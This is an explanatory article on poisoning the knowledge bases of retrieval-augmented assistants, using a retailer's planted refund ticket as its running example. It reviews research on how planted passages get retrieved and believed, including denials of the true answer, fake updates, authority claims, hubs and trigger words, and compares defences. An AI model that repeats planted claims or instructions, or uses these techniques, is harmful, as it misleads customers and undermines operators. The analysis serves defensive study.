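### Web pages and saved memories

An attacker who publishes a web page doesn't need a ticket form. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated an attack on Bing's chat in 2023, and there is some evidence that people outside security research are trying related techniques. In February 2026 Microsoft published a count of attempts to plant recommendations in assistants' memory. The count doesn't show how many attempts succeeded or how many users later received different advice, but operators shouldn't assume that this kind of planting happens only in demonstrations.

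### What researchers have shown and what anyone has seen in use

None of these cases shows a plain false statement in a planted ticket changing a company's policy answer to a customer. But the parts of such an attack have all worked separately, and combining them seems feasible. In the Copilot study, a false business document got into an answer, and with an added instruction it displaced the true one. In EchoLeak, the assistant retrieved an outsider's text when an employee asked about an everyday subject. The Jira demonstration used an ordinary support ticket.

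The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Stolen data gives researchers something definite to report, and vendors have procedures for handling it. But a customer who is told "90 days" may never learn that it was wrong, and if she complains, the retailer will probably assume that the model made it up. Nobody can tell a planted ticket from an ordinary mistake without checking which passages the assistant retrieved.

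| Case | What somebody planted | How it reached the model | Demonstrated or seen in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfusedPilot, false figures only | False fact | Retrieved from shared files | Demonstration; the true figures also appeared |
| ConfusedPilot, with an added instruction | False fact and instruction | Retrieved from shared files | Demonstration; the true report disappeared from the answer |
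| Slack AI | Instruction | Retrieved from a public channel | Demonstration; Slack had no evidence of unauthorised access |
| EchoLeak | Instruction | Retrieved from an inbox | Demonstration; no customers affected, according to Aim Labs |
| GeminiJack | Instruction | Retrieved from a document, calendar event or email | Demonstration |
| Jira Service Management | Instruction | Ticket read directly by an agent | Demonstration |
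| Cursor connected to Jira | Instruction | Ticket apparently read directly by an agent | Demonstration |
| ForcedLeak | Instruction | Web-form entry apparently read directly by an agent | Demonstration |
| Bing's chat, 2023 | Instruction | Content that the assistant read | Demonstration |
| Microsoft's count, February 2026 | Recommendations | Aimed at assistants' saved memory | Attempts seen in use; effect on answers unknown |

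## How a planted document is retrieved and then believed

A ticket with a false refund period does no harm while it sits in the index. The retriever must place it among the top k passages for a customer's question, and the model must then give its figure as the answer. Zou and colleagues call these requirements the *retrieval condition* and the *generation condition*, and they designed the PoisonedRAG attack to meet both. ("Believed" is only shorthand for the generation condition.)

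Here *q* is the target question, *a* is the attacker's answer and *p* is the planted passage. The retrieval condition holds if *p* belongs to Rₖ(q), the top k passages for that question. For the generation condition, Zou and colleagues test whether the model answers *a* when *p* is the only passage in its prompt. They reason that a passage that works alone is more likely to work alongside others. That is plausible, but the test doesn't show whether *p* would still work in a real prompt about refunds, which would normally contain the returns policy too.

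Researchers usually score these attacks by *attack success rate*, the share of target questions that receive the attacker's answer.

### Texts that meet only one condition

Zou and colleagues compared PoisonedRAG with five other attacks, using Natural Questions, a set of real search questions with Wikipedia passages to answer them. For each target question, they planted five texts and the retriever returned five passages.

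| Planted text | Planted share of the top five | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question, repeated, with no answer | 100% | 3% |
| Unreadable text optimised for the retriever | 99% | 1% |
| Unreadable text optimised to force the answer | 0% | 2% |
| The false claim alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer, with the question in it | 73% | 62% |
| The question followed by the false claim (PoisonedRAG) | 96% | 97% |

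The repeated question took all five top places because no text resembles a question more than the question itself, but it failed because it gave the model no false answer to repeat. Zhong and colleagues' 2023 attack, which uses unreadable text optimised for the retriever, failed for the same reason. The false claim filled fewer than half of the places but succeeded for 69% of the questions, since the model doesn't need to see all five copies of a falsehood to repeat it.

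PoisonedRAG puts the question in front of the false claim. In this version, the attacker cannot read the knowledge base, inspect the retriever or query the model. The attacker needs only the question, a false answer and another language model to write about 30 words of supporting text, which took at most two or three attempts on average. A stronger version, in which the attacker knows the retriever's internal parameters, also succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, so hiding the choice of retriever would not have made the attack less successful.

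A planted document doesn't always need to repeat the question, either. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, the false claims alone filled 99% of the top five results, and the attack succeeded every time. Those questions tend to name several people or places, and text that answers one will probably repeat the names. A search for tickets that copy a common question word for word would miss such planted text.

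### Why a ticket can outrank the policy page

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with embeddings of only two numbers. Real ones have hundreds or thousands, so the scores below differ from those in the retailer's index. Suppose the embedding model produces these vectors, all of length 1:

- the customer's question: (0.6, 0.8)
- the official returns page: (0.96, 0.28)
- the planted ticket: (0.8, 0.6)

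With vectors of length 1, the inner product and cosine similarity are the same. The scores are

question and official page: 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.576 + 0.224 = 0.80

question and planted ticket: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96

The ticket's vector is about 16 degrees from the question's, and the official page's is about 37 degrees from it. With k = 1, the retriever would pass only the ticket to the model.

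Suppose the first number measures how much a text deals with company rules and the second how much it deals with a shopper and her purchase. Dimensions in real embeddings rarely have such clear meanings. The official page is almost all rules. The question is mostly about a shopper who wants to return a jacket, and so is much of the ticket.

Something similar can happen in a real index. A passage from the policy page may cover refunds, exchanges, sale items and return postage together, and its single embedding has to represent all four. It may also use words like "merchandise" and "proof of purchase", while customers write "I bought a jacket" and "send it back". A ticket usually describes one problem in the words that the next customer with that problem will use. A planted ticket gets this advantage without special optimisation, and so do honest tickets. Zou and colleagues worked with Wikipedia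 and general web pages, so it is unknown how often a ticket would outrank a policy page.

The retailer can use the same effect by opening its refund passage with the question as customers ask it. If that moved the page's vector to about (0.70, 0.71), its score would rise to about 0.99 and it would rank first. That would help the true policy reach the model, but the ticket would still be in the top three.

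In experiments by Zou and colleagues, changing the retrieval method made little difference to how often the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded. On Natural Questions, its success rate was between 95% and 97% with the three retrievers they tried. Switching from the inner product to cosine similarity raised the rate from 97% to 99%.

### Five planted passages for each question

For their main results, Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions from each of three datasets. Natural Questions has 2.7 million passages, HotpotQA has 5.2 million, and MS-MARCO, a collection of web documents found through Bing, has 8.8 million. The chosen questions all had short factual answers, such as a date or a name. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each question, then checked that it was wrong.

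Without an attack, PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, correctly answered 70% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 80% of those from HotpotQA and 83% of those from MS-MARCO. With five planted texts per question, it gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of them, respectively. Seven other models from the same period, including GPT-4, gave the attacker's answer between 88% and 98% of the time.

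A larger index did not protect against the attack. In another test, the researchers put the same planted texts into an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, nearly eight times as many as in the Natural Questions set, and the success rate stayed between 94% and 100%.

The main reason for caution about the 97% figure is that Zou and colleagues planted five texts and retrieved five, so the model's evidence was almost entirely false. In the prompt, printed in their appendix, they told the model to answer from the supplied passages but didn't mention what to do if the passages disagreed. The result shows that models will repeat a false answer in this situation, even about facts they may have learned in training, but not what a model does when the prompt also contains the official policy.

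### How true passages change the result

Zou and colleagues also fixed the number of planted texts among the five passages that PaLM 2 received:

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When one of the five passages was false, the model gave the false answer about half the time. This does not necessarily mean that it went against a majority, because the other four passages may not all have supported the correct answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini check the top five passages for 50 Natural Questions queries in a system without planted texts. For most queries, fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer. The rest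 were on topic but didn't help answer the question.

The retailer is in a similar position. Of the top three passages retrieved for the jacket question, two support different answers and the third, on exchanges, supports neither.

Retrieving more passages can bring in more true ones. When the system retrieved 50 passages for each HotpotQA question, the five planted texts made up about a tenth of what the model read, and their success rate fell from 99% to 41%. However, this made the prompt much longer, and an attacker could raise the success rate again by planting more texts. If a retailer has only one page on refunds, retrieving more passages can't add a second official answer.

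Two retrieval methods that check passages or answers more carefully helped somewhat. Self-RAG uses a model trained to decide when to retrieve and to criticise its own output, and CRAG adds a component that grades the retrieved text. Both favour relevant evidence, which included the planted texts. PoisonedRAG succeeded 73% to 87% of the time against Self-RAG and 74% to 78% against CRAG.

The attack succeeded least often against an agent that writes its own searches and can search several times before answering, with rates of 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO. Zou and colleagues don't explain the drop. The agent's searches may have differed from the questions the attacker had prepared for, and so retrieved more genuine passages.

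Some failures had a different cause. In one case, a planted text claimed that chemists in a "chemically-revised universe" had renamed the acetate ion the sulfate ion. GPT-3.5 still answered "acetate ion", even though every passage it received came from the attacker. The planted text had included the correct name, and Zou and colleagues suggested that attacks might work better if they left the correct answer out.

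### A single passage that disputes the true answer

Later researchers found that including the correct answer in a planted passage can help an attacker, provided the passage gives a reason to reject that answer. In Zhang and colleagues' CorruptRAG attack, a single passage presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 85% to 97% of the time, depending on the version of the attack and on which of four OpenAI models wrote the answers. A single PoisonedRAG text succeeded 52% to 69% of the time on the same models.

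CorruptRAG also remained more effective than PoisonedRAG when Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that strengthens the evidence for the correct answer. PoisonedRAG's success rate with one planted text fell from 69% to 14%, while the two versions of CorruptRAG fell only from 97% and 95% to about 80%. If a passage explains why other sources give a different answer, more sources with that answer don't count so clearly against it.

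In the retailer's case, a ticket that only mentions a 90-day refund period conflicts with the 30-day period without explaining why. If the ticket also calls 30 days the old period, it appears to resolve the conflict. A genuine announcement of a longer refund period would look much the same, and the model should follow it, so operators can't simply tell the model to distrust every claim of a change.

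The August 2026 paper *DenialRAG* tested this effect with planted passages of at most 100 words that name the correct answer, deny it and give a reason for the supposed mistake. Across four models, removing the denial reduced the attack's success rate by an average of 17 percentage points, more than removing any other part the researchers tested. Finding the correct answer, "30 days", in a ticket is therefore no sign that the ticket is harmless.

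AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025), uses a single passage that covers every element of the question, attributes the false answer to a respected institution and adds a recent date. Averaged across six models, it succeeded for 87% of HotpotQA questions, 82% of MS-MARCO questions and 78% of Natural Questions. The authoritative text on its own reached the retriever's top five for only 65% of Natural Questions, compared with 94% for the full passage, so it had fewer chances to influence the answer.

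The same attack was weaker in conversation. When Chang and colleagues added three rounds of related dialogue before the target question, the success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA, and by 20 and 17 percentage points on the other two datasets. They suggest that the dialogue may have contained support for the correct answer. Customers also often chat before asking their main question, but a message like "my parcel came on Tuesday" contains no information about refund periods, so it may not weaken the attack in the same way.

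*ToxicRAG* extends the idea of an update with a short story in which events overturn the accepted answer and several institutions endorse the new one. The attack succeeded between 61% and 91% of the time, but the tests used small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and ran once, without margins of error. The indexes were also small. The one for Natural Questions held only 115 to 127 genuine passages, and the researchers added 100 planted ones, one for each target question, so nearly half of that index was poisoned.

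In the study's tests on Natural Questions, a planted passage ranked first for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG, but the attack succeeded at most 46% of the time. Under ToxicRAG, a planted passage ranked first for only 47% of questions, yet the attack succeeded at least 86% of the time. The ranking figures are rough because they count passages planted for any of the 100 questions. Even so, an operator who inspects only the first search result could miss the passage that changed the answer.

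#### The same attacks in another team's hands

Researchers who propose an attack usually report the highest success rates for it. The *DenialRAG* team retested several earlier attacks, and the results for GPT-4o on Natural Questions show how much the numbers can change:

| Attack, one passage per question | Success in the study that proposed it | Success in the later retest |
|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a language model | 85% | 44% |
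| AuthChain | 81% | 51% |

The studies used the same answering model and retrieved the same number of passages, but the later team kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack, so every successful attack had to change a correct answer. The questions, the planted texts and the version of the retriever probably differed as well. The attacks still worked around half the time, but the success rate in a single paper is a poor estimate of the rate in another system.

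### Authority, recency and what the model already knows

Chang and colleagues tested separately whether signs of authority could outweigh both true documents and the model's own knowledge. They used 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval. For each question, they replaced the correct answer in a genuine document with a wrong one. They made a second version of this false document that added an institution's backing and a recent date, then tested both versions against a growing share of true documents.

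| Share of true documents | GPT-4o, plain false document | GPT-4o, with authority and date |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 18% | 56% |
| Two thirds | 8% | 44% |
| Three quarters | 3% | 46% |

The percentages are attack success rates. Adding more true documents greatly reduced the success rate of the plain false document. But when the false document included an institution and a date, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer almost half the time, even when three quarters of the documents were right. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed the same pattern.

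The experiment can't separate the effect of the institution from that of the date, because the researchers added both at once. They also had a language model write the new text, which may have matched the question better than the original did. Asking for 25 authorities instead of 5 made little difference to *ToxicRAG*'s success, so if such names do persuade a model, a handful may be enough.

None of these endorsements was real. A model that reads "confirmed by head office" in a ticket cannot check with head office. Unless the software supplies provenance, the model can judge the claim only by its wording, which a customer can write as easily as a manager can.

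Rewriting true documents can also make them more persuasive. Chang and colleagues rewrote genuine supporting documents so that each one covered all the elements of the question and connected them. With three false documents for every true one, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 80% with the original documents to 88% with the rewritten ones. The retailer could apply this by stating the refund period, its starting date and the exceptions in one self-contained passage. The improvement would be modest, but the page would also be better for customers.

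Earlier studies reviewed in *DenialRAG* also report that models often answer from a retrieved passage rather than from their training if the passage is coherent and looks authoritative. Confident passages with explanations or citations may have more influence than hesitant ones. This could put an honest policy page at a disadvantage, because lawyers favor qualifiers such as "in most cases" and "subject to approval", which an attacker can leave out.

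Chang and colleagues chose questions that GPT-3.5 could already answer, so a model's own knowledge probably protected it in their experiment. That knowledge would help less with one shop's refund period, so the 18% rate for a plain false document against one true document may be too low for the jacket question. None of these studies tested private company policies.

### Newer models

PaLM 2 and GPT-4 have long had successors, so their results can't settle how vulnerable a current assistant is. The tests in *DenialRAG* included GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash, again with one planted passage among the five that the retriever returned. These are average success rates across Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, worked out from the published results and rounded:

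| What the passage contains | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim (PoisonedRAG) | 34% | 54% | 41% | 43% |
| Evidence and authority (AuthChain) | 52% | 63% | 38% | 44% |
| A supposed update (CorruptRAG) | 46% | 84% | 79% | 52% |
| A denial of the true answer (DenialRAG) | 52% | 69% | 40% | 52% |
| A direct instruction | 45% | 94% | 55% | 37% |

Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.2 gave the attacker's answer more often than the older GPT-4o for every type of passage. GPT-5.5 resisted denials and appeals to authority better than GPT-5.2 did, but passages presented as updates still worked on it 79% of the time. Testing a support assistant with only one kind of planted passage could therefore be very misleading.

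These rates may also be too high, because the researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the response. Suppose the assistant tells the customer that she has 30 days and adds that one ticket mentions 90. By that rule, the attack succeeded even though she received the right answer. When Zou and colleagues judged GPT-4's answers on Natural Questions by hand, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 97% to 92%. In one response, GPT-4 had said the false answer was true only "in an alternate universe". The overcount could be larger for newer models if they discuss conflicting sources at greater length.

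Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, separate answers that only mention the attacker's claim from answers that endorse it. They found that changing this criterion could change which defence performed best. *ToxicRAG* used a language model to judge whether each answer adopted the false claim, but tested only small models.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026), a smaller comparison, also found wide differences between models. It reports results for 15 attack scenarios on five models. Success ranged from 47% on GPT-5.3 to 93% on Llama 4, with GPT-4o at 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 60%. The gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-4o is a single scenario, which is weak evidence of progress, but the seven-scenario gap between GPT-5.3 and Llama 4 is harder to dismiss.

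Better reasoning can make some attacks more effective. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes an attack that spreads false evidence over several documents, which the model must connect to reach the wrong conclusion. Its success rate on the Natural Questions dataset was 88% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 84% with Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning, but only 46% with the much smaller Llama-2-7B, which often failed to connect the documents. Gemini and Llama come from different companies and generations, so size may not be the only cause of the gap, but it is plausible that a model that struggles to combine evidence is harder to mislead this way.

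Reasoning helps a model reject a false claim when it has something to check the claim against. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) tested AI agents that solve computer-security challenges with the help of a knowledge base. Claude Opus 4 accepted some false claims that Opus 4.6 rejected. When an attack failed, the agent had often read the planted text and rejected it after reasoning about it. A security agent can check a claim against general knowledge of how software behaves, but a support assistant has much less to check a 90-day refund policy against, because many real shops offer one.

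## How one document reaches questions its author never saw

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker knew the target question word for word. Someone who opens a support ticket can't know what the next customer will type, so these attacks might look like laboratory curiosities. Whether the ticket still works depends on how far the customer's question strays from the one its author had in mind. Suppose the author was thinking of "How long do I have to return a jacket?" The ticket might also come up for:

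- the same question in other words ("Can I still send this coat back?")
- a different question on the same topic ("Do I get my money back on a gift?")
- a question on an unrelated topic ("How do I get a stain out of suede?")
- any question that contains a word the attacker has chosen, such as a brand name

Papers use terms like "universal" and "query-agnostic" for quite different items on this list, and some are much harder to achieve than others.

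### Hubs and the hub count

Some texts are near neighbours of very many questions. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) credits Radovanović and colleagues with defining these *hubs*, points in a high-dimensional space that are among the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of other points. Hubs arise naturally, but an attacker can also try to make one.

For a set of questions Q, the *hub count* of a passage *d* is the number of questions whose top k includes it:

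Hₖ(d) = the number of questions q in Q for which d ∈ Rₖ(q)

Each question retrieves k passages, so the hub counts of all passages add up to k times the number of questions. If the retailer ran 10,000 customer questions against its 200,000 passages with k = 3, the counts would add up to 30,000, an average of 0.15 per passage. Most passages would have a count of zero. The returns policy could reasonably have a count of 1,500 because many customers ask about refunds, but the same count for a single customer's ticket would need explaining.

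A small example shows how one text can match different questions. Suppose the first number in each embedding measures how much a text deals with refunds, and the second how much it deals with delivery. Someone plants a ticket about refunds for late parcels in a retailer's knowledge base, and its embedding is (0.71, 0.71). The retailer's refund page is at (0.96, 0.28) and its delivery page is at (0.28, 0.96).

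| Customer's question | Embedding | Planted ticket | Refund page | Delivery page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long do I have to get a refund? | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Can I get a refund if my parcel came late? | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| My parcel is late. Can I send it back? | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| When will my parcel arrive? | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

With k = 1, the ticket ranks first for the two middle questions, so its hub count is 2. With k = 2, it is retrieved for all four. If the retailer had no delivery page, the ticket would also rank first for the last question with a score of only 0.71, because the refund page scores 0.28. A planted text ranks first whenever all the genuine passages score lower, even if its own score is mediocre.

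The ticket sits at the best possible point for reaching all four questions. For *m* questions and a planted passage *p*, the average score is

(1/m) Σ f(qᵢ) · f(p) = q̄ · f(p)

where q̄ is the average of the question embeddings. A passage therefore gets the highest average score by pointing in the same direction as the average question. Here the average is (0.6, 0.6), which is the ticket's direction exactly. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, built their attack on this relationship.

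The length of q̄ is the highest average score that any passage embedding of length 1 can reach, about 0.85 in the example. It is close to 1 when all the questions concern refunds, because their embeddings point in similar directions. If the questions range from refunds to suede to gift cards, their embeddings partly cancel out, q̄ is shorter, and no single passage can be close to all of them.

That limit applies to cosine similarity. Retrievers that use the inner product also give longer vectors higher scores. If the ticket's vector were twice as long, it would score at least 1.4 on every question in the table and outrank both official pages each time. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared nine retrievers and found the inner-product ones more vulnerable.

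### The same question in other words

Rewording a question gives limited protection. In *UniC-RAG*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 500 questions from each of three public question sets, sorted them into groups of about five similar questions, and wrote one planted text for each group. Each text combined a string optimised for the retriever with an instruction to send the user to a website. They also ran a fourth test on 48 million Wikipedia passages, reusing the Natural Questions queries. On average, at least one planted text reached the top results for 93% of questions, and the model gave the link in 81% of its answers.

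The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini rephrase every question. When the system retrieved five passages, the share of answers containing the link fell from 82% to 76% on Natural Questions and from 73% to 53% on MS-MARCO, but didn't fall on HotpotQA.

This attack, which Geng and colleagues call "universal", covers many subjects at once, but the attacker needed to know the retriever's internal parameters and all 500 questions in advance. The paper also describes a harder version, in which the attacker prepares with one set of questions and attacks another, but reports no results for it. Its only evidence about unseen questions is from tests on rephrasings of questions the attacker already had.

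### Other questions on the same topic

The attacker in *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) has neither advantage. The attacker cannot see the retriever, the knowledge base or any user's question, and plants only one document. To make it, the attacker takes a genuine document, uses a language model to guess what different kinds of people might ask about it, and rewrites it with false claims and wording that matches the guessed questions.

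The experiment ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections, each trial using a real question that the attacker had not seen. In one version, the attacker changed a single fact and the question was about that fact. In the other, the attacker wanted to mislead people about anything in the document. The published success rates cover only the trials in which the planted document reached the top five, so the last column below multiplies each success rate by the share of trials in which that happened.

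| Collection | Attacker's target | Reached the top five | Changed the answer once there | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | One fact | 76% | 78% | 59% |
| Financial reports | One fact | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| News events | One fact | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Biomedical papers | Whole document | 40% | 47% | 19% |
| Financial reports | Whole document | 41% | 43% | 17% |
| News events | Whole document | 90% | 18% | 16% |

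Guessing how people would ask about one fact worked well. Covering a whole document was much harder, but a one-in-six success rate would still be serious for a shop that answers thousands of refund questions a month. For the retailer, this suggests a ticket about the 90-day period would affect many differently worded questions about the deadline, and fewer about gifts or return postage.

Retrieving more passages didn't help in these tests. When the system retrieved 20 passages instead of 5 from the biomedical collection, the single-fact document reached the model more often (95% of trials) but changed the answer less often once there (63%), so the combined rate stayed at about 60%. Adding correct documents worked better. With five documents supporting the true answer instead of one, the rate at which the planted document changed the answer fell from 78% to 63%.

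Chen and colleagues also tested a cruder attack, PoisonedRAG with guessed questions in place of the real ones, and it reached almost as many questions. In the whole-document test, its texts reached the top five in 32%, 43% and 93% of trials, against 40%, 41% and 90% for the new attack. The new attack's elaborate rewriting mostly made the document more persuasive. Being about the right subject and containing a plausible question was nearly enough to get a document retrieved.

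Ben-Tov and Sharif found crude text less of a threat. Passages merely stuffed with sample questions failed with nearly all of the nine retrievers they tested. They also tested optimised passages, with an attacker who could read the retriever's parameters. For each of eight concepts from MS-MARCO, such as Harry Potter, they optimised passages on half of the related questions and tested them on the other half. With six of the retrievers, at least one of ten planted passages reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen questions, on average. These tests measured only retrieval, so they don't show how many answers would have changed.

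Competition from genuine passages may explain part of the disagreement. A large web collection contains many genuine passages about Harry Potter, and a crude text has to outrank them. The retailer has one refund policy, but its index also holds 149,000 ticket passages, and thousands of those may be about refunds. Genuine tickets would therefore keep a planted one out of the top three for some questions, but they would also keep out the official page.

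### Questions on unrelated topics

The best-known results for unrelated questions come from Zhong and colleagues, whose 2023 attack optimised passages for one retriever at a time. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes that they assumed the attacker had a complete training set of questions. The next table gives the share of new questions from Natural Questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20.

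| Retriever | 1 planted passage | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84% | 98% | 99% |
| Contriever, further trained on MS-MARCO | 0.5% | 53% | 81% |
| ANCE | 1% | 15% | 34% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0% | 11% | 28% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0% | 4% | 19% |

The 84% figure depends almost entirely on Contriever. With the other four retrievers, a single passage reached almost nobody. Other results obtained with Contriever also deserve caution. Geng and colleagues used it by default, and when they switched to DPR on HotpotQA, the share of questions that retrieved a planted text fell from nearly 100% to between 61% and 64%.

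The passages also rarely worked on retrievers other than the one they were made for. When Zhong and colleagues tested passages made for one model on a closely related one, fewer than 0.5% of questions retrieved them. No questions retrieved them with unrelated models or with BM25, a standard keyword search method. The attack was also weaker when each passage had to open with a fixed false claim about the government. A single passage then reached 12% of questions on Contriever, and ten reached 60%.

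Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the experiment with a stronger method, optimising on 25,000 varied search questions and testing on about 7,000 others. With most of the nine retrievers, a single planted passage never reached the top ten, and 100 passages reached it for between 5% and 20% of the questions. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* cites a much more alarming result, in which one hub ranked first for 84% of test queries, but that was in image search. An attacker can adjust an image's pixels in tiny steps, whereas text changes only by whole words or pieces of words.

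Text written for one question is usually retrieved only for that question. Geng and colleagues tested an attack in which each planted text opens with a copied question, and they aimed 100 such texts at 100 of their 500 questions. In three of the four tests, the texts reached the top five results for 16% to 20% of all the questions, so they hardly spread beyond the 20% they targeted. On HotpotQA they reached 42%, perhaps because questions that name several people or places are easier to match.

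For a support system, planted text that reaches unrelated questions is a minor danger compared with text that reaches a family of related ones. To reach unrelated questions, the attacker would have to know or guess the retriever and plant dozens of passages of odd-looking text. Guessing can work because many systems use free public models, and one that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested had been downloaded more than 300 million times by February 2025. But a false refund period does nothing when the customer is asking about suede. To do harm whatever the question, the text needs a general instruction, such as to refuse to answer or to give out a link. Such instructions can work. In tests by Geng and colleagues, at least 85% of known HotpotQA questions got a refusal when the planted texts included an instruction to refuse. These attacks are closer to vandalism and phishing than to a false policy, though,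 and a customer who gets a refusal at least knows that something has gone wrong.

However, Ben-Tov and Sharif's passages, optimised on general web searches, did noticeably better on specialised collections about finance and science than on general ones. The researchers suspect that narrow subjects are easier to cover. A shop's customers also ask about a fairly narrow range of things, so the low rates for web search may understate the risk to the retailer, though none of these studies tested a support desk.

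*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) makes a similar distinction between universal hubs, which many irrelevant queries retrieve, and concept-specific hubs, which only queries about a chosen subject retrieve. Defences designed for hubs that arise naturally failed against concept-specific hubs.

### Questions that contain a chosen word

*Phantom* (2024) describes a planted document that the retriever should return only when a customer's question contains a particular trigger word. The researchers tested ordinary words as triggers, including "nfl", "olympics", "basketball" and "disney". The attack succeeded 93% to 96% of the time when the aim was to make the model refuse to answer, and 63% to 90% of the time when the aim was a biased opinion. These figures measure changed answers, but the tests again used Contriever, with Vicuna-7B, a small and dated language model.

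BadRAG extends the idea to a group of words. According to *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025), the attacker collects terms that suggest a subject. For "Republican", these include "Governor", "Red States" and "Pro-Life". The attacker then optimises a passage to score high for questions with those terms and low for others. Both attacks assume that the attacker can read the retriever's parameters.

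A trigger attack works only if the user's question contains the trigger, so Chen and colleagues dismiss such attacks as impractical. Their objection is fair when the trigger is a secret code, but much weaker when it is something customers already type, such as the name of a shoe brand. A rival manufacturer could plant a ticket that makes the assistant disparage the brand, and a retailer who tested the assistant with general questions would see nothing unusual.

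An attacker may not need to optimise the text for a trigger, because a ticket about the brand's shoes will come up for questions about those shoes anyway. Optimising makes the text more selective, so that it also doesn't come up for other questions.

### Long tickets and many tickets on one theme

The easiest way to reach more questions is to write more text. Chen and colleagues observed that covering too many different questions in one document can blur its embedding and make it harder to find for any of them. Ingestion partly solves this problem for the attacker because it splits the document into passages and gives each one its own embedding.

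A customer might submit a rambling ticket of 4,000 tokens, roughly 3,000 words, that describes returning a jacket, a gift and a pair of sale shoes and mentions 90 days each time. The default settings in OpenAI's file-search tool, 800-token passages that overlap by 400 tokens, would split the ticket into nine passages. One may match questions about gifts and another questions about sale items. Because the passages overlap, nearly every sentence appears in two neighbouring ones. If both score well, a single false sentence can take two of the three places in the retailer's top k, and the model receives what looks like two sources in agreement.

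Several short tickets can do the same. In the biomedical tests by Chen and colleagues, planting five differently worded versions of a document instead of one raised the rate of changed answers from 78% to 90%. Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack on single concepts also reached more questions when they planted five passages instead of one, and more again with ten. At the retailer, ten tickets from ten email addresses, each about a different kind of return, would cover much of what customers ask about refunds. The author would not need to know how the retriever works or use unusual wording.

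Honest customers can have the same effect. If dozens of them mentioned an old 90-day Christmas promotion in tickets about different purchases, those tickets together could reach more refund questions than any one planted document.

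## Testing how exposed a system is

Published success rates were measured on other people's systems, and many of the tests skip steps that a working product performs. Researchers often index short texts whole, send the retriever's results to the model without reranking them, and ask the target question in exactly the words the attacker prepared for. When three studies from 2026 restored some of these steps, most of the older attacks became much weaker, but a few newer ones were barely affected.

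### Putting the missing steps back

Splitting can hurt an attacker because a document may resemble a question closely as a whole while each piece of it resembles the question much less. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured this loss with a *signal retention rate*:

signal retention = highest score of any single passage from the document ÷ score of the whole document

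A value of 1 means that splitting did not weaken the attack. With 100 planted documents for Natural Questions and passages of 128 characters, the median was between 0.30 and 0.34 for three earlier attacks, including PoisonedRAG, and 0.81 for a new attack that the team built to survive splitting and reranking. They estimate that a passage needs a value of about 0.70 to get past a reranker reliably, and every document from the earlier attacks fell below that.

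A 128-character passage holds only about 20 words, however, while a PoisonedRAG text has about 30 plus the question. With 512-character passages, the earlier attacks kept roughly 70% of their signal. OpenAI's default passage of 800 tokens is several times longer than that and would hold a typical refund ticket whole, so the retailer shouldn't count on splitting for protection.

The same team compared success rates in a simple system and in one that splits documents and reranks the results. These are the figures for GPT-4o on Natural Questions:

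| Attack | Retriever and model only | With splitting and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% | 13% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90% | 15% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% |
| The team's new attack | 93% | 92% |

An operator who tried only PoisonedRAG on the fuller system would see 13% and might conclude that the system was fairly safe. The new attack shows that this conclusion could be badly wrong. The results should be read with some caution, because researchers who propose an attack benefit when older ones fail, and the paper contains at least one inconsistency. The text reports a fall of 19 percentage points when one component of the attack is removed, but the table shows a fall of 49.

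An attack's success also depends on how the user words the question. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on a system that used 128-token passages and gave three of them to the model. When the user asked the exact question the attacker expected, the best earlier attack, AuthChain, succeeded on 54% of questions about Harry Potter, and the team's own attack succeeded on 88%. Slight rewording reduced the success of earlier attacks by a further 40% to 50%, but reduced that of the new attack by only 7%.

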